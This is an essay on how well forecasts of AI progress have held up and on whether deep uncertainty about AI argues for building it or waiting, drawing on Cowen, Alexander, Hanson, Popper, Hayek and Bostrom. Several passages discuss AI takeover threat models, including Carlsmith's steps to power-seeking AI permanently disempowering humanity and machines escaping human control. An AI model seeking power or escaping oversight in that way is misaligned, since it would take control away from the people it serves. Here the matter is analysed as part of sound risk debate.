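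The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI. Their largest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. That 2.3 per cent forecast earns a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. Language models also did better than most participants expected on school competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects and reading long texts. Across all four tests, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent.

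The same people overestimated green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their underestimate of AI didn't come from general pessimism about technology, and they couldn't have corrected it by being more optimistic about everything.

Over the 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. In 2026 the institute reported that recent test results suggested the median expert in its newer panel was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

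People who follow AI closely have done better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares 421 people's forecasts with the 2025 results. AI Digest ran the survey, and most respondents came from its newsletter and social media.

| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (a human expert baseline is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
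| Fixing bugs in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

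Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low, and the one on fixing bugs was too high. The mathematics score rose by nearly 17 points in the year, so a forecaster who expected no change would have done badly. These figures may understate how hard it is for developers to predict what a particular model will be able to do, because it takes only one company's model to set the year's record score.

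Forecasts written as stories are harder to score. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean pace is 75 per cent if each of the 15 numerical predictions, seven of which were about computing power, counts equally.

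Scoring even one of these predictions takes some judgement. In the story, AI fixes 85 per cent of a set of real software bugs by the middle of 2025, but the group gave the best actual score as 74.5 per cent. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits the same model with 80 per cent and a newer one with 82 per cent at the end of September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores come from letting a model make several attempts at each bug and choosing one. The forecast was made only about four months ahead, so being a month late was a fairly large error.

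Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were accurate. As it predicted, AI agents became useful to programmers but remained unreliable as personal assistants. However, the story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the group later estimated that the real lead was no more than two months.

A scenario also differs slightly from a forecast. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that vaguer claims are more likely to come true. The scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but by publication in April 2025 the team expected somewhat slower progress, so their actual expectations were less wrong than the 65 per cent figure suggests.

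By early 2026 some forecasts were too low again. That January, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made new predictions, including one about the length of software task AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reports that this forecast already looked clearly too conservative by early March, less than two months later.

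Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described widespread use of chatbots and enormous spending on AI well before most people expected them. He was sometimes too cautious about dates. He predicted that AI would match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but a system from Meta was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The essay is impressive, but people still read it because it held up, and nobody has gone back and scored all the other essays about AI that people wrote in 2021.

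The State of AI Report, an annual review run by an investor, has kept a record of its failed predictions as well as its successful ones. It marked 69 of its own year-ahead predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 (48 per cent) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The success rate is hard to interpret because the report chose the questions, marked its own answers and gave no probabilities.

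### From test scores to jobs, growth and safety

The 421 forecasters in the AI Digest survey were much less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about test results. They predicted about half the revenue that the three companies earned. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that with the right one they would still have forecast no more than about $19 billion. They also expected public concern to rise to about three times the level it reached. Some thought AI would disrupt the job market in 2025 and frighten people.

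The forecasters underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow and overestimated public concern about AI. A forecaster who had expected AI to have a bigger impact overall would have improved her revenue forecast but made her forecast of public concern worse.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had the same weakness. It gave AI-driven propaganda and censorship a large role, and the blog Second Thoughts quotes a member of the AI 2027 team acknowledging that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known set of 2024 essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the eight main predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade, and much of what Aschenbrenner said about rivalry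 between countries depended on it.

Experts can also be wrong about a simple effect over a few months. In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced programmers working on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. Economists and machine-learning researchers had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40 per cent, and the programmers had predicted 24 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had sped them up.

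The trial had only 16 programmers and used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI does for programmers now. AI Futures Project compares it with a later survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI had about doubled their coding speed. That estimate rests on people's impressions, which the trial had shown to be unreliable. AI Futures Project is therefore unsure how much AI was speeding up AI research even in the year it was assessing.

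Economists also have trouble measuring AI's effect on jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records for 25,000 workers, found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours up to the end of 2024. Both findings can be right, since a firm can stop hiring junior workers without cutting anyone's pay. But if economists need years of data to establish what has already happened to clerks, they will also need years to judge forecasts of what will happen to them, and will disagree a lot about how accurate those forecasts were.

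Some forecasts about jobs can't be scored. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk from computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Total employment has since grown, but that doesn't refute the estimate, because a job can be at risk and survive. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answer was that AI could feasibly do 21.5 per cent of paid human tasks at the time, and would be able to do 40 per cent within five years and 60 per cent within ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but it can't be checked because there is no agreed list of all paid tasks, or agreed test of when it becomes feasible to automate one.

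Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe an earlier survey, from 2016, in which experts gave contradictory answers. When asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the experts gave a median answer of about 45 years. The median rose to 120 years when the question was about machines outperforming people at all jobs, which was meant to be logically the same question. Averages of such forecasts are therefore less precise than they look, since a small change in wording moved this one by about 75 years.

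Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over a decade, whereas the Plan A scenario has economic growth of 50 per cent in a single year. His decade runs to about 2034, so nobody can fully check his estimate until then.

Safety forecasts have had one kind of test, in the AI Digest survey, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for models acting on their own, and both ratings rose. The median was only 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that rating rose too. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give much useful help to someone without expert training. But the ratings are OpenAI's judgement of what the models it sells can do, so someone could forecast them all correctly without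 being able to predict how many attacks would follow.

Forecasts of the largest harms are only opinions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups had spent months exchanging arguments and were offered money for persuading one another, but their estimates had hardly changed.

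### Curves that bend

The history of technological prediction is another reason for doubt. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly because they disagree about how history works, which technical knowledge can't settle. People who expect AI to transform society assume that technology will keep growing exponentially, while sceptics assume that growth will slow or that nobody can predict it.

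Their oldest example is the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled, extended the pattern to technology and then to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The physicist Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake. He prefers S-curves, which start like exponential growth and then flatten out. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of people. In the United States, about 92 per cent of people now use the internet, and the share is still rising.

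Both men could have looked at good data and still gone wrong. Suppose a technology starts at 1 per cent of its eventual ceiling and grows along a standard S-curve, at first almost doubling every year. After three years it has reached 7.5 per cent, where true doubling would have given 8, a difference that is very hard to measure. After seven years it has reached 56 per cent, where true doubling would have given 128. Because the early data fit both curves, the forecaster has to choose between them on other grounds, and that choice determines most of the long-range forecast.

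Fisher and Severini think that those who expect a transformation carry the heavier burden of proof, because their forecast depends on exponential growth continuing. They add that if companies and governments believe powerful AI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, which makes its arrival more likely.

Their examples are well chosen, though Muehlhauser's complaint was about choosing examples. Adams overestimated and Modis underestimated, so together they are a reason to be less confident in forecasts, but not to expect less of AI in particular. They also don't affect forecasts of a year or so, because the two curves nearly agree over that period. This fits the record fairly well, since people who extended recent trends in test scores through 2025 usually came close without needing to know where the ceiling was.

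### AI systems as forecasters

Some people hope that AI will do the forecasting, and its forecasts have improved. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus between July and October 2023, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median of the human crowd, and did no better than answering 50 per cent every time. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which had 60 questions about the following weeks and months, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth against several hundred human entrants. On the Forecasting Research Institute's test in October 2025, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model 0.101, where lower scores are better.

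An AI program can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a year, while a person might answer a hundred, so people can learn much more quickly whether events the program gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. It can also answer the same question again after every piece of news. A few such programs would probably be worth having if a government wanted early warning of layoffs or of a rise in cyberattacks.

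The program learns, however, from questions whose answers are known. A developer can train it on thousands of elections, court cases and share prices, but not on transitions to superintelligence, because none has happened. Its score on questions with known answers is evidence of how well it would predict such a transition only if the same skill works for both.

There is little evidence that people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about events one to six months ahead. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Forecasting Research Institute staff compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers at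 every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Comparing track records therefore doesn't settle the argument about extinction, because there are forecasters with good records on both sides.

Short-range scores may also reward forecasters too much for habitually predicting no change. That prediction did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It is right in most years, and it would have earned an excellent score for someone around 1760 who was asked every year whether Britain was about to industrialise. A forecaster who is good at noticing when change is coming might score worse than others for a long time.

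Forecasters therefore have a decent record on AI test scores about a year ahead, and on some slow political changes over decades. Their record on revenue, public opinion and the speed of programmers is short and includes large errors. They have no record of forecasting what transformative AI will do to wages, governments or human survival. The next questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fall due in 2030, including one on the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force. This will be one of the first chances to properly score probability forecasts, made years ahead, of a possible effect of AI on a whole society.

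## If nobody can foresee the outcome, is that a reason to go ahead or to wait?

Even if nobody can forecast what transformative AI will do to society, people still have to decide whether to build it. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks they should go ahead. He made his case in March 2023 in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog he co-writes. It runs roughly as follows:

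1. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea of the changes they would bring. People can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but not the later ones.
2. AI is a change of this kind, so nobody can foresee where it will lead. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, and existential risk is only one distant possibility among many.
3. The longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a transformed society would hold together.
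4. Keeping things as they are isn't an option. Most living Americans have known only a world that their country dominated and in which technology never changed radically, and that period is ending anyway.
5. AI could bring immense benefits, including help with other existential risks. If the United States waits, China may build it first.
6. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen calls his attitude radical agnosticism. He still supports research on alignment and has funded some of it. He also makes a broad forecast that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also helped bring on the wars of religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would choose the press again. But if we can learn that much about AI from the history of printing, we aren't completely ignorant of the outcome. His case for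 going ahead therefore depends partly on a forecast.

He expected readers to object that nobody would board an aeroplane without knowing whether it could land safely. He replied that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they decide about AI, because the old stability is ending, and that they may as well get some benefit in return.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that refusing AI would keep the world as it is. But two uncertain choices needn't be equally dangerous. Someone who had to leave a flooding town by plane would still want to know which plane a mechanic had checked, and whether there was time to check another. Cowen would have to compare the risks of going ahead with the risks of waiting, which someone thoroughly agnostic about the outcome can't do.

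### What Cowen has said since

In an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk. In *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead*, he returned to the example of the printing press. People solved very few of its safety problems in advance and could not have solved more, so he thinks the best way to make AI safe is to build it, offer it to users and keep improving it. That works for faults that appear while people can still fix them, but those who fear extinction doubt that every serious fault will appear in time.

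More recently he has stressed rivalry and momentum. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, Cowen (2026) warned against the government slowing AI because America's enemies won't slow theirs. That summer, he wrote in The Free Press that when a friend asked what could stop AI or significantly slow it down, he answered "Not much." If he is right, the argument about foresight matters less, because nobody could act on it.

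Cowen has also repeatedly challenged pessimists to bet on their beliefs. In a Bloomberg column, Cowen (2023) reported that when he asked them whether they had changed their investments to match, they almost always said no. He has continued to press them for predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that most of the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was bullish, and that some of it, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, had paid off well.

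The Nvidia advice was a good bet on AI becoming powerful, but its success is not evidence about whether powerful AI will be safe. It is also hard to profit from predicting extinction, because a bet against the market pays off only if other investors become afraid while there is still time to spend the winnings. How pessimists invest is therefore only weak evidence of what they believe, and it doesn't show whether they are right.

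Cowen has endorsed some preparation. According to a Cato Institute podcast, he was among hundreds of people who signed a 2026 statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. The signatories said that it could bring both great wealth and large-scale job displacement, and that economists and policymakers must act now to build "guardrails". Cowen can agree with this and still think each detailed scenario is unlikely, but asking for guardrails against job losses implies that he thinks some broad effects are foreseeable enough to prepare for.

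### What Popper and Hayek showed

Cowen also says in his post that at some point a person's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to take over and pull her away from worries about extinction. He doesn't explain the reference, but Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper both wrote about why people can't predict the course of history.

Popper set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against the belief, which he found in Marxism, that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, but no one can predict by scientific means what science will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So no one can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the idea with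 a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, spokes and axle, and in doing so invents it.

Popper's argument is a strong one against any detailed forecast of AI, whose future depends on discoveries that nobody has made. But Popper himself said that it does not rule out conditional predictions, about what will happen if certain conditions hold. People can also predict what an invention would do without knowing exactly how to make it.

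In March 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote to the British government about a possible uranium bomb. They badly underestimated how much uranium it would need, putting the amount at about a kilogram of uranium-235, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. But they correctly foresaw that such a bomb could destroy the centre of a large city and that its radiation would kill people. They also suggested that the best defence would be to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb, an idea that became the basis of nuclear deterrence.

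A bomb's effects are easier to foresee than a printing press's, because physics determines so many of them. Still, Frisch and Peierls show that people can sometimes foresee important consequences of a radical technology before it exists. Popper's argument doesn't favour going ahead either, since it applies to hopeful forecasts as much as to frightening ones. He advised reforming society in small steps, so that people could notice and correct mistakes. Someone could build AI in small steps too, but that would be different from rushing ahead.

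In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), Hayek argued that the behaviour of an economy or a living species depends on more facts than anyone could collect, so people can predict only the general pattern. Biologists can't use Darwin's theory to predict which species will be alive in a million years, but they can use it to rule out horses suddenly giving birth to winged foals. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek advised governments to treat society as a gardener treats plants, by providing good conditions for growth, rather than as a craftsman shapes an object.

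A Hayekian would have good reason to oppose a regulator who held AI back until she knew how it would affect each occupation. But a warning that people may lose control to more capable machines is a prediction about a pattern. Hayek's view allows such predictions, though it doesn't establish whether this one is true. If it ruled them all out, it would also rule out Cowen's claim that the good from AI will outweigh the bad.

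### The alien starship

Scott Alexander, who later contributed to Plan A, answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander couldn't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tested three possible versions on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

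Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill all of humanity, and that we should assume this low base rate until someone gives us a strong reason not to. But nobody has built AI smarter than people before, so nobody knows how often that ends badly, just as nobody would know how often alien visits end badly if a starship approached Earth for the first time.

Or perhaps he means that there are so many possibilities that each must be improbable. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago. Alexander says that if someone lists a hundred possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one of them, the chance of death isn't therefore 1 per cent, because the possibilities are neither equally specific nor equally likely. Anyone could lower the figure further by inventing more kinds of friendly alien.

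Alexander's last guess is that Cowen treats a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to the early days of Covid-19, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

All three versions concern the inference from "nobody can foresee this" to "extinction is unlikely". Alexander is right that this inference fails, but its failure doesn't refute Cowen's claims that stability is ending anyway or that China won't wait.

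### A detailed story and a broad outcome

Cowen is right that any detailed story about AI is improbable. But extinction could come about in many different ways, and its probability is the sum of theirs. If there were 200 mutually exclusive stories, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, and 60 of them ended in extinction, the probability of extinction would be 30 per cent.

Cowen could reply that arguments for extinction depend on a single long chain of claims. He mocks a "nine-part argument" built on concepts from an internet forum. The probability that every claim in a chain is true does fall quickly as the chain gets longer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the danger into six steps, from people being able to build the relevant systems by 2070 to those systems permanently disempowering humanity. He gave the steps probabilities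 of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming the steps before it, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that survival requires many things to go right, while any of several failures can lead to disaster. He therefore rejects the view that disaster requires a long chain of events.

Anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing the path to it into enough steps. To decide whether survival or disaster requires more things to happen, people have to argue about AI itself, such as how hard alignment is and whether developers would notice a failure in time. Cowen tells his readers not to get drawn into the details of AI technology, but his claim that extinction is a distant possibility depends on those details.

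### Does total ignorance mean 50 per cent?

Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent and said he had thought about it a lot. He said a person with total uncertainty should answer 50 per cent, for example when asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up.

The rule gives contradictory answers when it is applied to more than one claim about the same thing. Take three possible results of superintelligence:

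- Everyone dies.
- People survive but permanently lose control of their future.
- People survive and stay in control.

Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give each of the three claims 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent, although only one can be true. If she instead divided the probability equally among them, each would get about 33 per cent. If she then split survival into nine kinds of future, the chance that everyone dies would drop to 10 per cent, even though she had learned nothing more about AI. John Maynard Keynes pointed out this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), using the example of a book that might be red, black or blue.

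The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI will make research between 1 and 100 times faster. If she treats every speed in that range as equally likely, the middle of her forecast is about 50 times faster, and ten years of research would take about ten weeks. But the same range also means that ten years of research would take between about five weeks and ten years. She could just as well treat each of those durations as equally likely, and the middle of her forecast would then be about five years, even though what she knows hasn't changed.

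Alexander's rule is harmless for bloxors, because someone who doesn't know what the words mean can't list the alternatives. Someone who understands "AI kills everyone" can list them, but the probability she gets then depends on how she chooses to divide them up. Alexander warned Cowen about this problem when he objected to treating more and less specific scenarios as equally likely. Total ignorance therefore supports 50 per cent no better than it supports 1 per cent.

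Some philosophers prefer to represent deep uncertainty with a range of probabilities, such as 1 to 50 per cent, rather than a single figure. A range better reflects how little the forecaster knows, but it often won't help her decide what to do, because she might reasonably go ahead at the low end and refuse at the high end.

### Hanson's argument from past changes

Robin Hanson, an economist and Cowen's colleague at George Mason University, argues more from history than from our inability to foresee the outcome. Writing in Overcoming Bias in 2026, he observes that the world has gone through many huge changes over the past few centuries, most of them unprecedented in some respect. Each probably carried some risk of enormous losses. People who feared a change often managed to block it in some large region for a time, and he says this has on average gone quite badly for those regions. He therefore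 wants concrete reasons to expect a particular change to be unusually bad compared with this record before resisting it.

AI is unprecedented, but that isn't a reason to wait, because most earlier changes were unprecedented too. Hanson considers other reasons people give for waiting. He would insure people against job losses and use legal liability to modestly deter the worst scenarios. He rejects the claims that AI is an alien species, that many AIs will merge into a single agent, and that the change is impossible to forecast. Cowen disagrees with him about forecasting, although both would go ahead. Hanson also doubts that people would learn much during a pause, or that anyone would ever lift it.

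The argument depends on how well blocking technologies has worked out, and Hanson gives no list of cases. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, mentions several on the Cato Institute podcast. In the 1400s China gave up a fleet better than any in Europe. More recently, Europe turned away genetically modified food for a generation, and fear held back nuclear power. Nuclear power is probably his best example, because the alternative was often coal. The fleet is weaker evidence, since historians also point to the cost of the voyages and the need to defend China's northern border.

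Restraint has sometimes turned out well. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly demanding more evidence about it, while it caused birth defects in about 10,000 babies elsewhere. A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 would have spared several generations from lead poisoning. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research with doing much to keep the science from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks, but adds that commercial rivals restrain themselves less readily than scientific ones.

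Hanson could answer that these were small changes and that he is describing averages. But nobody can calculate the average without deciding which changes to count, and the most successful bans may be the hardest to assess, because no one knows what would have happened without them. His evidence also comes from regions that blocked a change while others adopted it, and part of the harm came from falling behind. That is a serious warning for a country thinking of pausing alone. In a worldwide pause, no region would fall behind the others, although everyone would still miss the benefits.

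### Which past cases count?

Alexander calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". One side says that people have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming and none has killed everyone, so the risk is close to zero. The other says that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, so the risk is close to 100 per cent. Neither comparison is very good, because most inventions couldn't pursue goals, and some early human species may have evolved into the next one rather than been wiped out by it.

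Hanson partly accepts the comparison with successors. He thinks of AIs as humanity's descendants, expects them to differ from us and to win conflicts with us, and thinks we should be as indulgent towards them as people usually are towards their descendants. He concedes that they might kill us but doesn't expect it. So part of his disagreement with the pessimists is about values. He might see a future in which AIs run everything and no longer share our goals as an ordinary change of generations, while many supporters of a pause would call it a catastrophe.

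Even if we set aside the question of which past inventions count, surviving a hundred of them can't rule out a 3 per cent risk of extinction from each. At that rate, only about one world in twenty would survive all hundred, but anyone alive to count would be in one of those worlds and so would find no extinctions in its past. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

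Philosophers dispute how much this weakens the evidence, but the record still has some value. If major inventions often came close to killing everyone, we would expect to find many that had killed a third or a half of humanity, because survivors would have recorded those disasters. We don't find them, which is some evidence that familiar kinds of invention are safe. How far that evidence applies to superintelligence again depends on how similar it is to those inventions.

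### The precautionary principle

People who see uncertainty as a reason to wait often appeal to the precautionary principle. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration that governments adopted in 1992, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A stricter version, the 1998 Wingspread Statement by a group of scientists and campaigners, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity.

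The Rio version is a good answer to anyone who insists on proof of danger before doing anything about AI. But it doesn't specify which measures to take, and someone has to estimate a measure's costs and benefits to find out whether it is cost-effective.

The Wingspread version demands more. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a strict principle defeats itself, because a ban can also risk harm. Supporters of a ban would have to prove it safe too, and nobody could do anything. Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations shows how precaution can cause harm. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced much of the lost electricity.

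If AI developers must prove that releasing a superintelligence won't cause a catastrophe, a consistent regulator would also have to ask whether holding it back might cause one. People might fail to stop a pandemic that AI could have stopped, or another country might build the same system in secret with fewer safeguards. The regulator can't foresee all the effects of either choice.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle in 2006 by limiting when it applies. He argued that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. They should also consider only realistic threats. Someone who is content with life as it is and considers extinction a realistic threat could use this rule to justify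 waiting. Someone with a fatal disease probably couldn't, because she cares a great deal about the gains AI might bring. Someone who expects a delay to end in war with China probably couldn't either.

### What each side has to add

A simple calculation shows why ignorance can't settle the matter. Let *p* be the probability of a permanent catastrophe if people go ahead, and *q* the probability if they wait. Let *L* be how bad the catastrophe would be, and *B* the other benefits of not waiting. Then it is better to go ahead if

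(*p* − *q*) × *L* < *B*

If the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the benefits are good, going ahead with AI makes sense only if it raises the risk of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. If the risk is 5 per cent with AI (*p*) and 1 per cent without it (*q*), people should wait. If *q* is 4.5 per cent instead, they should go ahead. Someone who has no idea what *p* and *q* are can't tell whether to wait or go ahead.

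Cowen's answer about the aeroplane amounts to treating *p* and *q* as roughly equal because both are unknown. The difference between them would then be close to zero, and almost any benefit would be enough to justify going ahead. But two unknown numbers needn't be equal. Hilary Greaves's philosophy paper *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes choices where we have no particular reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good or bad from choices where we have reasons on both sides. Someone deciding whether to cross the road now or a minute later may change the whole of later history, but she can ignore this because she has no more reason to expect the change to be good than bad. With AI, people have particular reasons to expect a catastrophe to become more likely, such as the help it could give to someone building a biological weapon, and particular reasons to expect one to become less likely,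 such as faster vaccines. Those reasons don't cancel out automatically, so someone has to weigh them.

People who argue for going ahead because nobody can foresee the outcome therefore need a prior, meaning a starting estimate of how dangerous a change like this is. Hanson bases his on earlier changes, and Cowen bases his partly on the printing press. Both estimates apply only if AI is similar enough to those cases.

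Arguments for waiting usually rely on irreversibility. According to Minval Politika's *«Слишком поздно»*, a Financial Times columnist argued in September 2026 that slowing down is the rational response to risks that are unknown, potentially enormous and hard to control. Uncertainty is the weakest of these reasons, because if the risks were unknown but the damage were easy to reverse, it would make more sense to try the technology and see. People who wait can usually still go ahead later, so waiting has an option value that an irreversible release lacks.

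People who favor waiting because a catastrophe would be irreversible also need to believe that it is likely enough to matter. Irreversibility alone would be a reason to refuse almost everything, including printing, since nobody could have undone its spread. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. If a government lifts a ban on AI development after ten years, people will have died in the meantime of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

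## What does delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a ten-year delay might lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. If launching it too early killed everyone, more than eight billion people would die and nobody would be born afterwards. Nick Bostrom has compared these losses twice, 23 years apart, and reached very different conclusions, mostly because he counted different people.

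### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space later than it could. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each life lasts a century, or about 3.2 billion seconds, each second of delay means about 30 trillion fewer lives, which Bostrom states as "over ten trillion".

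Bostrom's larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. A star could power about 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and running a mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup>, so the supercluster's roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars could support 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. If each life lasts a century, each second of delay loses about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives. Bostrom gives 10<sup>29</sup>, which is about three times too high, but his argument depends only on the number being huge.

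Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay, even though they seem to favour haste. If the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of it. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would add at least 1 per cent to its expected value. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about 10 million years, or more if the future would last longer.

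The impersonal view counts people who might exist as well as those who do. On this view, a ten-year delay is in itself no worse than an increase of a millionth of a percentage point in existential risk. Almost any reduction in risk would therefore justify the delay, but delaying would be a mistake if it raised the risk even slightly.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the answer is less clear on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we choose. If people alive today might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, delay could mean that more of them die before it arrives, so someone who holds this view has to weigh speed against safety.

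### Counting people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risks of building superintelligence against the risks of delay. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Some opponents warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody does.

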